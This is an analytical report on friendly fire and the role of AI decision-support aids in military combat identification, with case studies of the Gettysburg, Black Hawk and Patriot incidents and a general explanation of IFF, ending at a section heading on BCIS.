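# AI decision support, human-machine teams and friendly fire

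## Friendly fire and the kinds of AI that advise soldiers

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces during an attempt to attack an enemy. For example, an air-defence operator might see a new mark on the radar screen heading towards the battery. It could be an enemy missile, an allied jet on its way home or an airliner. The operator can fire, hold fire, send the mark a coded radio question, or ask headquarters who is flying there. Asking takes time, and the operator may have very little. The crew of an American Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had about one minute, according to Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence analysts who worked from the official inquiry.

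A contact is anything a sensor or observer has detected but no one has yet identified. Combat identification means determining whether a contact is friendly, neutral or hostile in time to act on the answer. Armed forces increasingly equip the people who do this work with decision support systems, or aids for short, which supply information, a classification or a recommendation and leave the decision to a person.

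The operator can make two kinds of error. A false hostile is a friendly contact treated as hostile, and a missed hostile is an enemy treated as a friend or mistakenly left alone. Only false hostiles produce friendly fire, but an aid should be judged on both errors, because a crew could avoid every false hostile by never shooting. An army officer told Garamone (1999), in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, that the US Defense Department had looked at tightening the rules on when troops may shoot, but that rules strict enough to reduce friendly fire let the enemy inflict more casualties. *Who Goes There* (1993), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, plots the same relation as a curve in which total losses first fall and then rise as precautions get stricter.

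### What counts

Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* explains that the US Army's definition covers only cases where the shooter was trying to kill the enemy or destroy his equipment. This excludes misfires, training accidents and soldiers who wound themselves cleaning a rifle. Gadsden and Outteridge report that when analysts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States met to compare records, they found that their national definitions differed on what the shooter intended, who the victim was, and whether a wound or a wrecked vehicle was enough to count.

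Most writers distinguish friendly fire from mistaken attacks on civilians. Bryant and Smith (2011), for example, in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, call mistaken attacks on civilians and neutrals "neutricide". The four-country group, however, agreed, for research purposes only, on a definition that covers the deliberate engagement of any "non-enemy entities" in the belief that they are enemy, which makes a mistaken attack on civilians a type of friendly fire. The same misjudgement may lead to attacks on soldiers or civilians, but the casualty figures below count only soldiers.

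Estimates of friendly fire depend on the definition used. James Hopkins, an American doctor who recorded the cause of every wound in his battalion in the Pacific and Burma, counted 16 per cent of the dead and 19 per cent of the wounded as friendly fire casualties, including those from weapon accidents. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that without the accidents, the figures drop to 13 and 14 per cent.

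### How common it is

For years, the standard estimate was that friendly fire caused 2 per cent of casualties. Steinweg traces the figure's authority to a 1982 study by Charles Shrader, who examined 269 incidents and gave "something less than 2 percent" as his best assessment, but later conceded that the truth might be much higher. Known incidents cannot really yield a rate, because nobody has counted the total casualties from which they came. In *Friendly Fire* (1992), Sa'adah, an army doctor, used the few surveys in which investigators had examined casualties from particular units one by one. He found rates five and possibly ten times as high, and called the old figure nonsense.

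The table gives the main counts. The rows for the Second World War use the US Army's narrower definition.

| War and force | What is counted | Friendly fire | Total | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44, one US battalion | Deaths | 13 | 99 | 13% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Same | Wounded | 36 | 254 | 14% | Same |
| Bougainville, 1944, US | Deaths | 60 | 392 | 15% | Same |
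| Same | Wounded | 149 | 1,386 | 11% | Same |
| Vietnam, 1967–69, parts of several US divisions | Killed and wounded, four weapon types only | 667 | 5,993 | 11% | Same |
| Gulf War, 1991, US | Combat deaths | 35 | 148 | 24% | Same |
| Same | Wounded | 72 | 467 | 15% | Same |
| Iraq, March–April 2003, US | Deaths from all causes | 19 | 139 | 14% | Gadsden and Outteridge |
| Iraq, March–April 2003, UK | Deaths from all causes | 6 | 33 | 18% | Same |

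The Vietnam figure is a minimum. The surveyors had no direct count of friendly fire, so the figure includes only wounds from four weapons that were almost certainly in American or allied hands, such as the M16 rifle and the Claymore mine.

For the two world wars as a whole, Bryant and Smith put friendly fire's share at 10 to 15 per cent, and Syms (2008), in *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts*, puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Ministry of Defence* (2002), puts the historical share at 10 to 15 per cent of friendly casualties. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the auditors relied on American research and Bryant and Smith on an earlier British paper. Detailed surveys are scarce, and the two Second World War surveys in the table cover jungle fighting. In The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025),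 the military historian Christopher Lawrence writes that he knows of no definitive study since that war. The same page quotes a wartime Canadian estimate that Allied artillery caused between 7 and 21 per cent of Allied casualties in a single operation. Ten to 15 per cent is a reasonable working figure, but any one campaign could fall well outside it.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The 1991 friendly fire figures caused alarm. Friendly fire accounted for 24 per cent of American combat deaths and 17 per cent of all American casualties, killed and wounded together (107 of 615). Comparing the 24 per cent for deaths with an older figure for all casualties makes the rise look steeper than it was.

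A bigger difficulty is that the usual rate divides friendly-fire casualties by all friendly casualties, so it rises when the enemy does little damage. If friendly fire kills ten soldiers and the enemy kills forty, the rate is 20 per cent. If the enemy kills 190, the same ten deaths make it 5 per cent, though the army is no better at telling friend from foe. In the 1991 Gulf War the enemy did very little damage. Bryant and Smith report that friendly fire caused nearly 80 per cent of British casualties in that war, but the total was small, and a single mistaken American air attack killed nine British soldiers.

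Steinweg describes two other ways of presenting the problem. One divides friendly-fire casualties by enemy casualties, on the argument that mistakes should be weighed against successful attacks. On that basis, the 35 American friendly-fire deaths of 1991 equal less than 0.2 per cent of the 20,000 or more enemy dead. The other gives only the number of victims. Writers often present results from different methods side by side without saying that the methods differ.

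The 2003 rows in the table can mislead in a similar way because their totals include accidents, which killed more British troops than the enemy did. Among deaths from enemy or friendly fire alone, friendly fire caused 6 of 14 British deaths (43 per cent) and 19 of 109 American deaths (17 per cent).

Closer examination of casualties tends to find more friendly fire. In 1991 American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could identify cases that would once have been blamed on the enemy. In earlier wars, Steinweg points out, clerks compiled casualty records far from the fighting and attributed nearly every wound to the enemy. On Bougainville the general survey attributed 15 per cent of deaths to friendly fire. The figure was 24 per cent in autopsies of about a quarter of the dead, though all of those men had died in the last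 month that the survey covered.

Syms tried to avoid the denominator problem by counting incidents per unit-day, meaning one day of combat for a battalion-sized unit. British forces had 0.08 incidents per unit-day in the Falklands in 1982, 0.23 in Kuwait in 1991 and 0.07 in Iraq in 2003. A sample from one division in Normandy in 1944 gave a rate of about 0.1. Syms calls these rates broadly similar and infers that human error matters more than technology. That reading is generous, because the Kuwait rate is about three times the other British rates, a difference Syms attributes to a short, intense campaign. Still, the rates did not fall steadily over sixty years of better radios and sensors. Nor could anyone judge whether an aid had succeeded or failed by comparing one war's percentage with another's.

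### From detection to assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment divides an attack into detection, classification, a decision and the attack itself. Adding a final check on the result makes five steps, and an aid can help with any of them.

Detection is noticing that something is there. An aid at this step mostly filters out clutter and brings the rest to someone's attention. Project Maven, a US programme begun in 2017, applies image-recognition software to drone video, which analysts had previously watched by eye. The military had more than four million hours of this video by 2019. Such a filter can make mistakes that go unnoticed, because nobody reviews what it discards.

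Identifying a contact involves several smaller questions, such as whether a warm shape is a rock or a vehicle, whether it has wheels or tracks, and whether a foreign-built tank belongs to an enemy or to an ally who bought the same model. An aid can classify the contact, and two older kinds of equipment also help identify it. IFF (identification friend or foe) sends a coded query and receives a coded reply from a friendly transponder. Friendly-force tracking, often called blue-force tracking, is a shared display of the reported positions of one's own units. It mainly supports situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next.

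Many older classifiers apply fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. Newer ones learn patterns from data, which lets them handle more variety but makes them depend on the examples they learned from. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat is scarce.

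A crew that identifies an aircraft as hostile must still decide whether to fire. The aircraft may be out of range, or a nearer threat may matter more. If a contact is still ambiguous, the rules of engagement determine whether the crew presumes it friendly or hostile. At this stage, a decision aid can warn the crew, for instance that a friendly patrol is close to the aiming point, or recommend that they fire or wait.

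In the action step, an aid can plan which weapon to use, from where and when. Relatively little friendly fire originates at this stage. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that modern weapons nearly always go where people aim them, and that most friendly fire happens because someone aimed at the wrong place.

Assessment means determining what the shot hit and whether to shoot again. Troops could once stop some mistaken attacks partway through, but the first round is now often fatal, so an aid that catches an error at this stage may help more in the next contact than in the current one.

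*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts aids by whether they describe data, make a prediction or prescribe a course of action. One product can do all three. A description leaves the operator to draw a conclusion, while a prescription supplies one. The operator may then follow the prescription although other available evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias), or may ignore an aid that would have improved the decision (disuse).

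A mistake kills someone only if it goes uncorrected at every step, so correct information at any step can prevent the death. The makers of a tracking display and the makers of an IFF set might therefore each say, truthfully, that their product would prevent 75 per cent of incidents. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that these percentages can't be added together, because many of the incidents are the same ones.

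### Who decides, and whether the machine moves

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Project Maven is decision support because it marks objects in an image and people decide what to do about them. A radar-seeking missile came close to being an autonomous weapon in 1991. After a person launched it, the missile lost the Iraqi radar it was meant for, searched for a signal and locked onto an American radar that no person had chosen as a target. The strike wounded two soldiers.

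A human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" are two arrangements between full human control and none. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. The Patriot crew of 2003 was in the loop when the system classified the Tornado as an incoming missile and the crew launched. A crew is on the loop if it sets its battery to fire by itself at anything it classifies as a missile, and keeps only the power to call off a launch. If that crew hesitates, the weapon fires. In principle, this is a large difference for friendly fire. It can shrink in practice, because a person with only a minute to decide and only the machine's classification to go on may approve whatever appears. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the human can become a rubber stamp in this way.

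AI systems also differ in whether they have a body. An embodied system is AI in a physical platform that moves or acts in the world. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, give the example of the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a piloted one to scout, jam radars, draw fire or strike. A software-only system affects the world only through the people or other systems that use its output, and their example is Project Maven. Both kinds can be part of a human-machine team, in which people and machines depend on each other to do a task. Such a team has to be judged by its joint result.

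An uncrewed wingman that scouts ahead, reports a contact and waits for the pilot to decide is embodied decision support, not an autonomous weapon. But it can collide with something or fly into the line of fire, and friendly gunners have to identify it. A wrong label from software alone hurts nobody until someone acts on it, but it can reach every command post on the network at once.

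## Finding what went wrong in past friendly-fire incidents

Whether a decision aid would have prevented a friendly-fire death depends on what caused the death. An investigator usually starts from the shot, because nobody disputes that it happened, and works backwards. The investigator asks what the people who fired believed the contact was, what their display showed, and what information the sensors and radio networks held, including any that never reached the display. The investigator also asks who else could have stopped the shot, what they knew, and how many seconds they had to act.

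These questions need separate answers because the same mistaken belief can have different causes. Suppose a ship's crew fires at a friendly jet, thinking it is a missile. The crew may have overlooked a mark on the display that correctly showed the jet as friendly. The ship may have received the jet's IFF reply but lost it to a software fault before it reached the screen. Or the jet may never have replied because its transponder was broken. The crew would give the same testimony in all three cases, but repairing the ship's software would help only if it had lost a reply, and a better classifier would not help if the crew had overlooked a correct label.

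Investigators also have to allow for hindsight. A clue that looks obvious a year later may have been one symbol among dozens on a screen that somebody glanced at for two seconds, so it is fair to judge the crew only by what they could have found out in the time they had. Most incidents also have several causes, and deciding which one mattered most is harder than listing them.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

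In December 2024 the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its accompanying warships and aircraft were in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships. The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran the group's air defence. Early on 22 December, local time, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18 jets, but nobody died. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed about 100 feet from the other jet and fell into the sea.

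The Navy released its 152-page investigation, heavily redacted, in December 2025. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), written by an Indian Air Force officer, draws a chronology from it. All times are in Greenwich Mean Time.

- **16:49 to 18:17.** The carrier launched defensive fighters, then an E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft, then a strike on Houthi positions. Gettysburg reported at 18:15 that it had lost Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share positions and identities.
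- **18:21.** The Hawkeye reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away.
- **20:03.** The strike jets reported that they had released their weapons. The Hawkeye tracked eight more threats, and the group diverted some strike jets and tankers to help with the defence.
- **21:51.** All the strike jets were back on the carrier. The Hawkeye, two defensive patrols and the tankers that refuelled them were still in the air.
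- **23:23.** Gettysburg detected two contacts coming in.
- **23:24.** The ship announced by radio that it was engaging one of them, and fired. It fired at the second contact about 40 seconds later.

Air Force Times puts the launches about a minute later, at 23:25 to 23:26. By either account, the crew fired one to three minutes after first detecting the jets. The officer in charge of anti-air warfare, the tactical action officer and the captain all took part in the decision. They believed they were firing in self-defence.

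#### What the crew believed

The crew believed the contacts were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Air Force Times also reports the assumption behind this belief: observers on Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. If they had been right, anything still flying towards the carrier would very probably have been hostile, and the crew could have worked that out by elimination, without learning anything more about the contact itself.

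The problems behind the mistake began well before the incident. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the cruiser Gettysburg had operated with the strike group it was defending on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a planned exercise for the whole group from ten days to two because it had too few supply ships to refuel the ships taking part. One strike group official told investigators that two days left no time to find out what did not work and try something else, so they just moved on to the next item on the list.

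Gettysburg also took no part in planning the strike. Shukla reports that the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters should hand a target to the ship's missiles. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected and the group gave strike jets new defensive tasks, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors about it. Later, as aircraft returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged.

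The crew had never properly understood the plan, which then changed. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reported that there also seemed to be some confusion about whether the Houthi attack was over, and that fatigue may have contributed.

When Gettysburg launched its first missile, the leading jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. So one part of the strike group was bringing the jet in to land while another mistook it for a missile. The jet's crew had switched off their electronic warfare equipment for the landing. They saw the launch and assumed Gettysburg was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them.

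#### What the display showed

Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown". None of the published accounts describes the software labelling them hostile. After several hours of defending the group against real missiles and drones, it was people who mistook the jets for missiles.

The label "unknown" is ambiguous. The ship may have sent its coded question and received no answer, which is some evidence that the contact is not a friend (how much depends on how often friends fail to reply). Or the ship's IFF may be faulty, in which case the missing answer is no evidence at all. An operator who sees the same symbol in both situations will interpret it according to whether he or she believes the equipment is working. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" on Gettysburg that IFF and Link 16 were working.

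The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' view that "multiple data points" should have marked the jets as friendly. The redacted text leaves it unclear which ones they meant, but the jets' flight path was plausibly one of them. Anti-ship cruise missiles generally fly faster than 300 knots and much closer to the water than the jets did, and an operator with time to think might have noticed the difference. But a jet returning to a carrier flies straight at the ships, as an attacking missile does.

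#### What the sensors held

Gettysburg had several independent ways to recognise a friendly jet, and most of them were in poor condition that night.

IFF had the worst problems. Shukla found that the watch officer's logbook for the preceding week recorded an average of eleven failures a day of Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF, when there should have been none. The system failed and had to restart five more times in the last five hours. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the symptoms that sailors described to investigators. Some IFF returns on the screen were out of date, some Mode 5 returns did not appear, and some replies were not matched to the right contact in the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. When that last fault occurs, a friendly reply can reach the ship without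 protecting the aircraft that sent it.

Link 16 should have been a second safeguard, since each aircraft uses it to report its own position and identity. But it had been unreliable for weeks, and on the night of the shootdown it was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The outage ended more than two hours before the shots, so it can't be the whole explanation. The investigators also listed a separate fault in how Gettysburg handled the aircraft's own position reports, which seems more directly linked to the shootdown.

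The ship had also reduced the coverage of its main radar so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The Hawkeye overhead was having trouble with its radar. Each of these failures was tolerable while the other systems worked. A crew that knows it has lost IFF can fall back on Link 16, and a crew that knows it has lost both can ask the Hawkeye or the carrier.

Many sailors on Gettysburg told investigators they knew that IFF kept failing. But nobody reported the last five failures up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF. As the jets were coming back, a new shift was taking over the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The fault was recorded in a logbook and people going off duty knew about it, but the Washington Times reports that the incoming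 operators did not.

A warning on the display that IFF had failed five times since the evening began would have been easy to add and might have changed how the new shift interpreted the word "unknown". But with eleven failures a day, sailors would have seen eleven warnings a day, and people get used to warnings. The warning would have removed a bad reason for thinking the jets hostile, but it wouldn't have identified them, and the crew would still have believed that all the friendly aircraft were down.

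#### Who could have stopped it

The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act on his own judgement unless a superior overrules him. Gettysburg therefore did not need permission to fire. It announced what it was doing, and the safeguard depended on somebody on the carrier objecting.

Nobody stopped the shooting in time. At 23:25, according to Air Force Times, the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio circuit called for the shooting to stop. The investigators found that the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group's staff, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The two accounts are compatible if the calls came from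 others, such as the aircrews.

The five minutes are the most quoted detail of the incident, but an order in the second, third or fourth minute would have come too late for either jet, because Gettysburg fired the second missile about 40 seconds after the first. Such an order might have protected a third aircraft, which Gettysburg also targeted but did not fire on. Somebody had to intervene before the first launch to save the first jet, and within the next 40 seconds to save the second. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. They also concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

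The second finding is fair in that the carrier knew it had jets on approach, but there was little time to use that knowledge. Somebody on the carrier had to hear Gettysburg's announcement, connect the track number with a particular jet, and break in on the radio in under a minute. People who have trained together can often do this. An aid might do it more reliably by comparing every announced target with the list of aircraft that have checked in to land, which would not require sophisticated AI.

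Communication also failed on the ship. Gettysburg's helicopter was approaching the deck when the ship fired its first missile, and nobody had told the helicopter's crew about the launch. The flash overwhelmed their night-vision goggles, and the ship fired the second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

#### Blaming the captain, the crew or the equipment

The investigators mainly blamed the captain. They judged his decision to fire against the "totality of information available" to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him.

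These findings are consistent, but they address different questions. A captain is responsible for knowing the information his ship has, so the Navy can reasonably hold him to everything in the logbook and on the network when it decides on discipline. Someone designing an aid has to ask what the captain had in mind at 23:24, because the aid is meant to close the gap between that and the information on the ship. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, took part of the blame for failing to assess the combined risk of worn equipment and an unpractised group.

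Published accounts disagree about how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names three causes: too little training together, a failure by the cruiser's crew to speak up forcefully, and poor cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, though the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets showed up as unknown. The passages TWZ quotes from the investigation explicitly name the deficient IFF and Link 16. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet and that the service had set out to fix the software. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the system that connects a warship's radar, displays and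 weapons. A reader of the press summary alone would see only a training problem, which is about half of the explanation.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) also reports that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew of Gettysburg trusted the system to mark friends as friends, and treated the absence of a mark as information. They had no recommendation to obey, whereas over-reliance usually suggests someone obeying a wrong one, which is the form that most laboratory experiments study.

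Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that a group with known faults in IFF and its data links should have tightened central control. Shukla also criticises the division of labour, in which an officer on the carrier controlled the fighters while Gettysburg controlled the missiles. This second criticism is persuasive. The case for central control is weaker, because asking permission takes time and a working network, and Gettysburg could count on neither while real missiles were arriving. A narrower rule might have been enough, such as requiring a check with the carrier before firing at an unknown contact whenever IFF had failed that day.

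### The Black Hawks of 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies had set up after the Gulf War. It was daytime and the weather was clear. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters to look at them but mistook them for Hinds, Soviet-built gunships that Iraq flew, and his wingman did not correct him.

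The decisive error here was the pilots' visual misidentification of the Black Hawks. The helicopters carried external fuel tanks, which made their outline more like a Hind's, and the pilots had little practice in recognising helicopters from above and at speed. The pilots had also tried IFF, but the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, so the fighters received no reply on one mode, and on a second, encrypted mode the lead pilot got at most a brief one.

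Expectations contributed to this incident, as they did on Gettysburg. The fighter pilots understood that no allied aircraft would enter the zone each day until fighters had swept it, and they did not know that the Army's helicopters routinely did so. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controlled traffic in the area, had tracked the Black Hawks earlier in the flight, but nobody on board told the fighter pilots that the helicopters in front of them might be American.

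An image classifier in the cockpit might have caught the mistake, and this incident is the strongest case for such software. But the classifier would have needed training images of Black Hawks with external fuel tanks fitted. If it had been trained on images of the helicopter without them, it could have misidentified the same outline that misled the pilots. It would have been simpler for the AWACS crew to tell the pilots that the helicopters were friendly.

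GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the Air Force's investigation and interviewed more than 160 people, including families, aircrews and members of the investigation board. But the Defense Department prevented the auditors from interviewing key officials, including the officers who had convened the proceedings. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident about what happened in the air, but less confident about how the Air Force decided who was responsible.

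### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, two British Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The first landed safely. A Patriot missile hit the second, killing both crew members.

In this case the Patriot system itself wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. This classification implied that the battery was the target, so any delay looked dangerous to the crew. An "unknown" label would have left them room, at least in principle, to question what the contact was. With a missile apparently heading for them and about a minute to act, they had a strong reason not to.

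According to Shukla, the American board found that the battery had fired in self-defence and that the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. The Royal Air Force's inquiry also pointed to the rules of engagement, the crew's training, and the criteria by which Patriot classified a contact as an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them.

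The Patriot crew had very little other evidence to weigh against the machine's classification, which is why the term "automation bias" doesn't quite fit. The inquiry found that the battery lacked communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Shukla argues that there was no serious threat from anti-radiation missiles in that region, and that a deliberate pause could have given the system time to correct its classification, or the crew time to check the track by other means. That may be true, but a pause is easier to recommend when you know that the supposed missile was an aircraft.

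On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system, as with the Tornado, misclassified an aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that IFF had performed poorly, that the system's operation was largely automatic, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when hesitation is the greater danger. But in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft and very few enemy missiles over Kuwait and Iraq. Under those conditions, even a low error rate will lead the system to classify some friendly aircraft as hostile, and the operator is there to catch those errors.

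In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, friendly aircraft were flying home towards the weapons that protected their base, and the defenders were cut off from the people who knew the aircraft's route. A better classifier would have addressed the central problem in the Tornado case, but on Gettysburg the ship was losing the data that a classifier would have needed most.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

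Two cases from the US-Iran war are too recent to trace in this way. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti aircraft reportedly shot down three American F-15E fighters. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) lists three F-15s among the friendly-fire losses of the war's early weeks.

Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026) argues that the US Army's new command network, IBCS, would probably have prevented the Kuwait incident. IBCS combines data from many radars and other sensors into one picture and passes a target to whichever interceptor is best placed to hit it. The article cites the network's use in Poland and successful flight tests in which it linked Patriot batteries, ground radars and the F-35 fighter.

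A shared picture is a reasonable idea because it would address the kind of isolation that the Patriot crew suffered in 2003, but there is not enough evidence to claim that it would have helped in Kuwait. If the shooter was a pilot, a better picture on the ground could have helped only if it reached the Kuwaiti cockpit, or a controller talking to the pilot, in time. If the pilot had the right picture and misread it, IBCS would have changed nothing. Successful test intercepts mainly show that the network can guide a missile to a target, and are much weaker evidence that it can stop an ally from shooting at the wrong one.

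In the second case, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, by the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Two days later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave the military's first public explanation, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). Its preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The command also said that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches at merchant ships and American forces, and that a full investigation was under way. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

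"Incorrect targeting" identifies who made the error but explains almost nothing about how it happened. The other aircraft's crew could have misread an accurate display, relied on an inaccurate one, or followed a controller's instruction. No published account attributes either the Kuwait shootdowns or the loss of the F-16 to artificial intelligence. The Navy took almost a year to publish its full account of Gettysburg, which differed considerably from the first official announcement. That announcement had mentioned only the jet that was lost, not the near miss or the third aircraft.

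### Which failures an aid could have reached

The table lists the failures in the three investigated cases and shows which of four remedies could have addressed each one. A better classifier is software that identifies a contact more accurately from whatever data it receives. A system-health warning alerts people that one of their data sources is failing. Better communication means that people or units pass on the information they hold. "Yes" means the remedy could have removed the failure or exposed it in time, and "partly" means it could have helped under favourable conditions.

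These marks are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading. The wrong classification in the Tornado case takes up a single row, but without it the Patriot crew would not have seen a missile to fire at. A "yes" also doesn't mean that the remedy would have prevented the shot, since the other failures in the same incident might have been enough to cause it. Two of the health warnings would have had to reach someone other than the ordinary radar operator. The Tornado's pilot needed to know that the IFF was broken, and on Gettysburg the strike group's staff needed to know as much as the ship's crew did.

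| Incident | Failure | Better classifier | System-health warning | Better communication | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF did not mark the jets as friendly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Same | The new shift and the group's staff did not know that IFF was failing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same | The ship and the Hawkeye both had reduced radar coverage | No | Yes | Partly | No |
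| Same | The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Same | The crew took "unknown" to mean a missile | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Same | Nobody on the group's staff ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | The pilots mistook the helicopters for Hinds | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Same | The helicopters used the wrong IFF code for the zone | No | No | Yes | Partly |
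| Same | The AWACS crew did not warn the fighters | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The system classified the aircraft as a missile | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Same | The Tornado's IFF was probably not working | No | Yes | No | No |
| Same | The battery had no link to the wider air picture | No | No | Yes | No |
| Same | The crew fired without checking the classification | No | No | Partly | Yes |

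## Working out whether a contact is friendly

Gettysburg's crew treated "unknown" as "enemy", an easy mistake because most identification equipment can confirm only one thing. A coded reply can confirm a friend, and a radar echo off the engine blades can confirm a type of engine, but a missing confirmation is harder to interpret. Britain's National Audit Office reports that the Ministry of Defence includes procedures in combat identification, alongside awareness and equipment, because "no purely technical solution exists".

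### IFF: question and reply

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the interrogator in the American Mark XII system sends its IFF query at 1.03 gigahertz, and a friendly transponder replies at 1.09. In the simpler modes, the query is a pair of pulses. If the pulses are 8 microseconds apart, the transponder replies with a code number identifying the aircraft; if they are 21 microseconds apart, it replies with the aircraft's altitude. The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 4,096 codes. Airliners use the same frequencies and formats for air traffic control.

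A reply on its own proves only that a friend is somewhere within range. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam, so the equipment can link the reply to one mark on the screen by matching it to whatever the radar detects in that direction. Gettysburg's equipment sometimes failed to make this match.

In the simple modes, a transponder replies to any query, including one from an enemy trying to locate friendly aircraft. Mark XII therefore has an encrypted mode, Mode 4, in which the query carries up to 32 extra pulses to prove that it comes from a friend. The transponder does not answer any query that fails this check, so a friendly aircraft whose code is out of date will not answer genuine queries either.

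An enemy can still try to trigger replies in order to locate aircraft, fake a reply to look friendly, or jam the signal. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they switched off their IFF as soon as they entered enemy airspace because they feared a query would give them away.

Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, changes its code every few seconds instead of once a day, according to Asia Times, and the Pentagon set June 2020 as the deadline for American systems to convert. It also has a last-chance query, which a shooter sends just before firing and which draws a reply even from a transponder on standby. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, examined Mode 5 in a large exercise off the US East Coast in 2013. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* found that many American transponders and interrogators worked together, but that Patriot and Aegis both needed to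 improve their use of the last-chance query. At first, Aegis could not start its Mode 5 interrogator because the published instructions were wrong. Some command systems could not pass a Mode 5 identification directly over Link 16 because they had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. A friend can therefore reply correctly, to equipment that works, and still appear as "unknown" on somebody else's screen. The services were already planning fixes, so the results do not explain what happened on Gettysburg eleven years later.

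A valid transponder reply is strong evidence that a contact is friendly. A contact that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a friend whose transponder is broken, jammed, switched off or set to the wrong code, as the Black Hawks' transponders were in 1994. It could also be an ally without compatible equipment, or a light civilian aircraft with no transponder.

### BCIS, the system for vehicles

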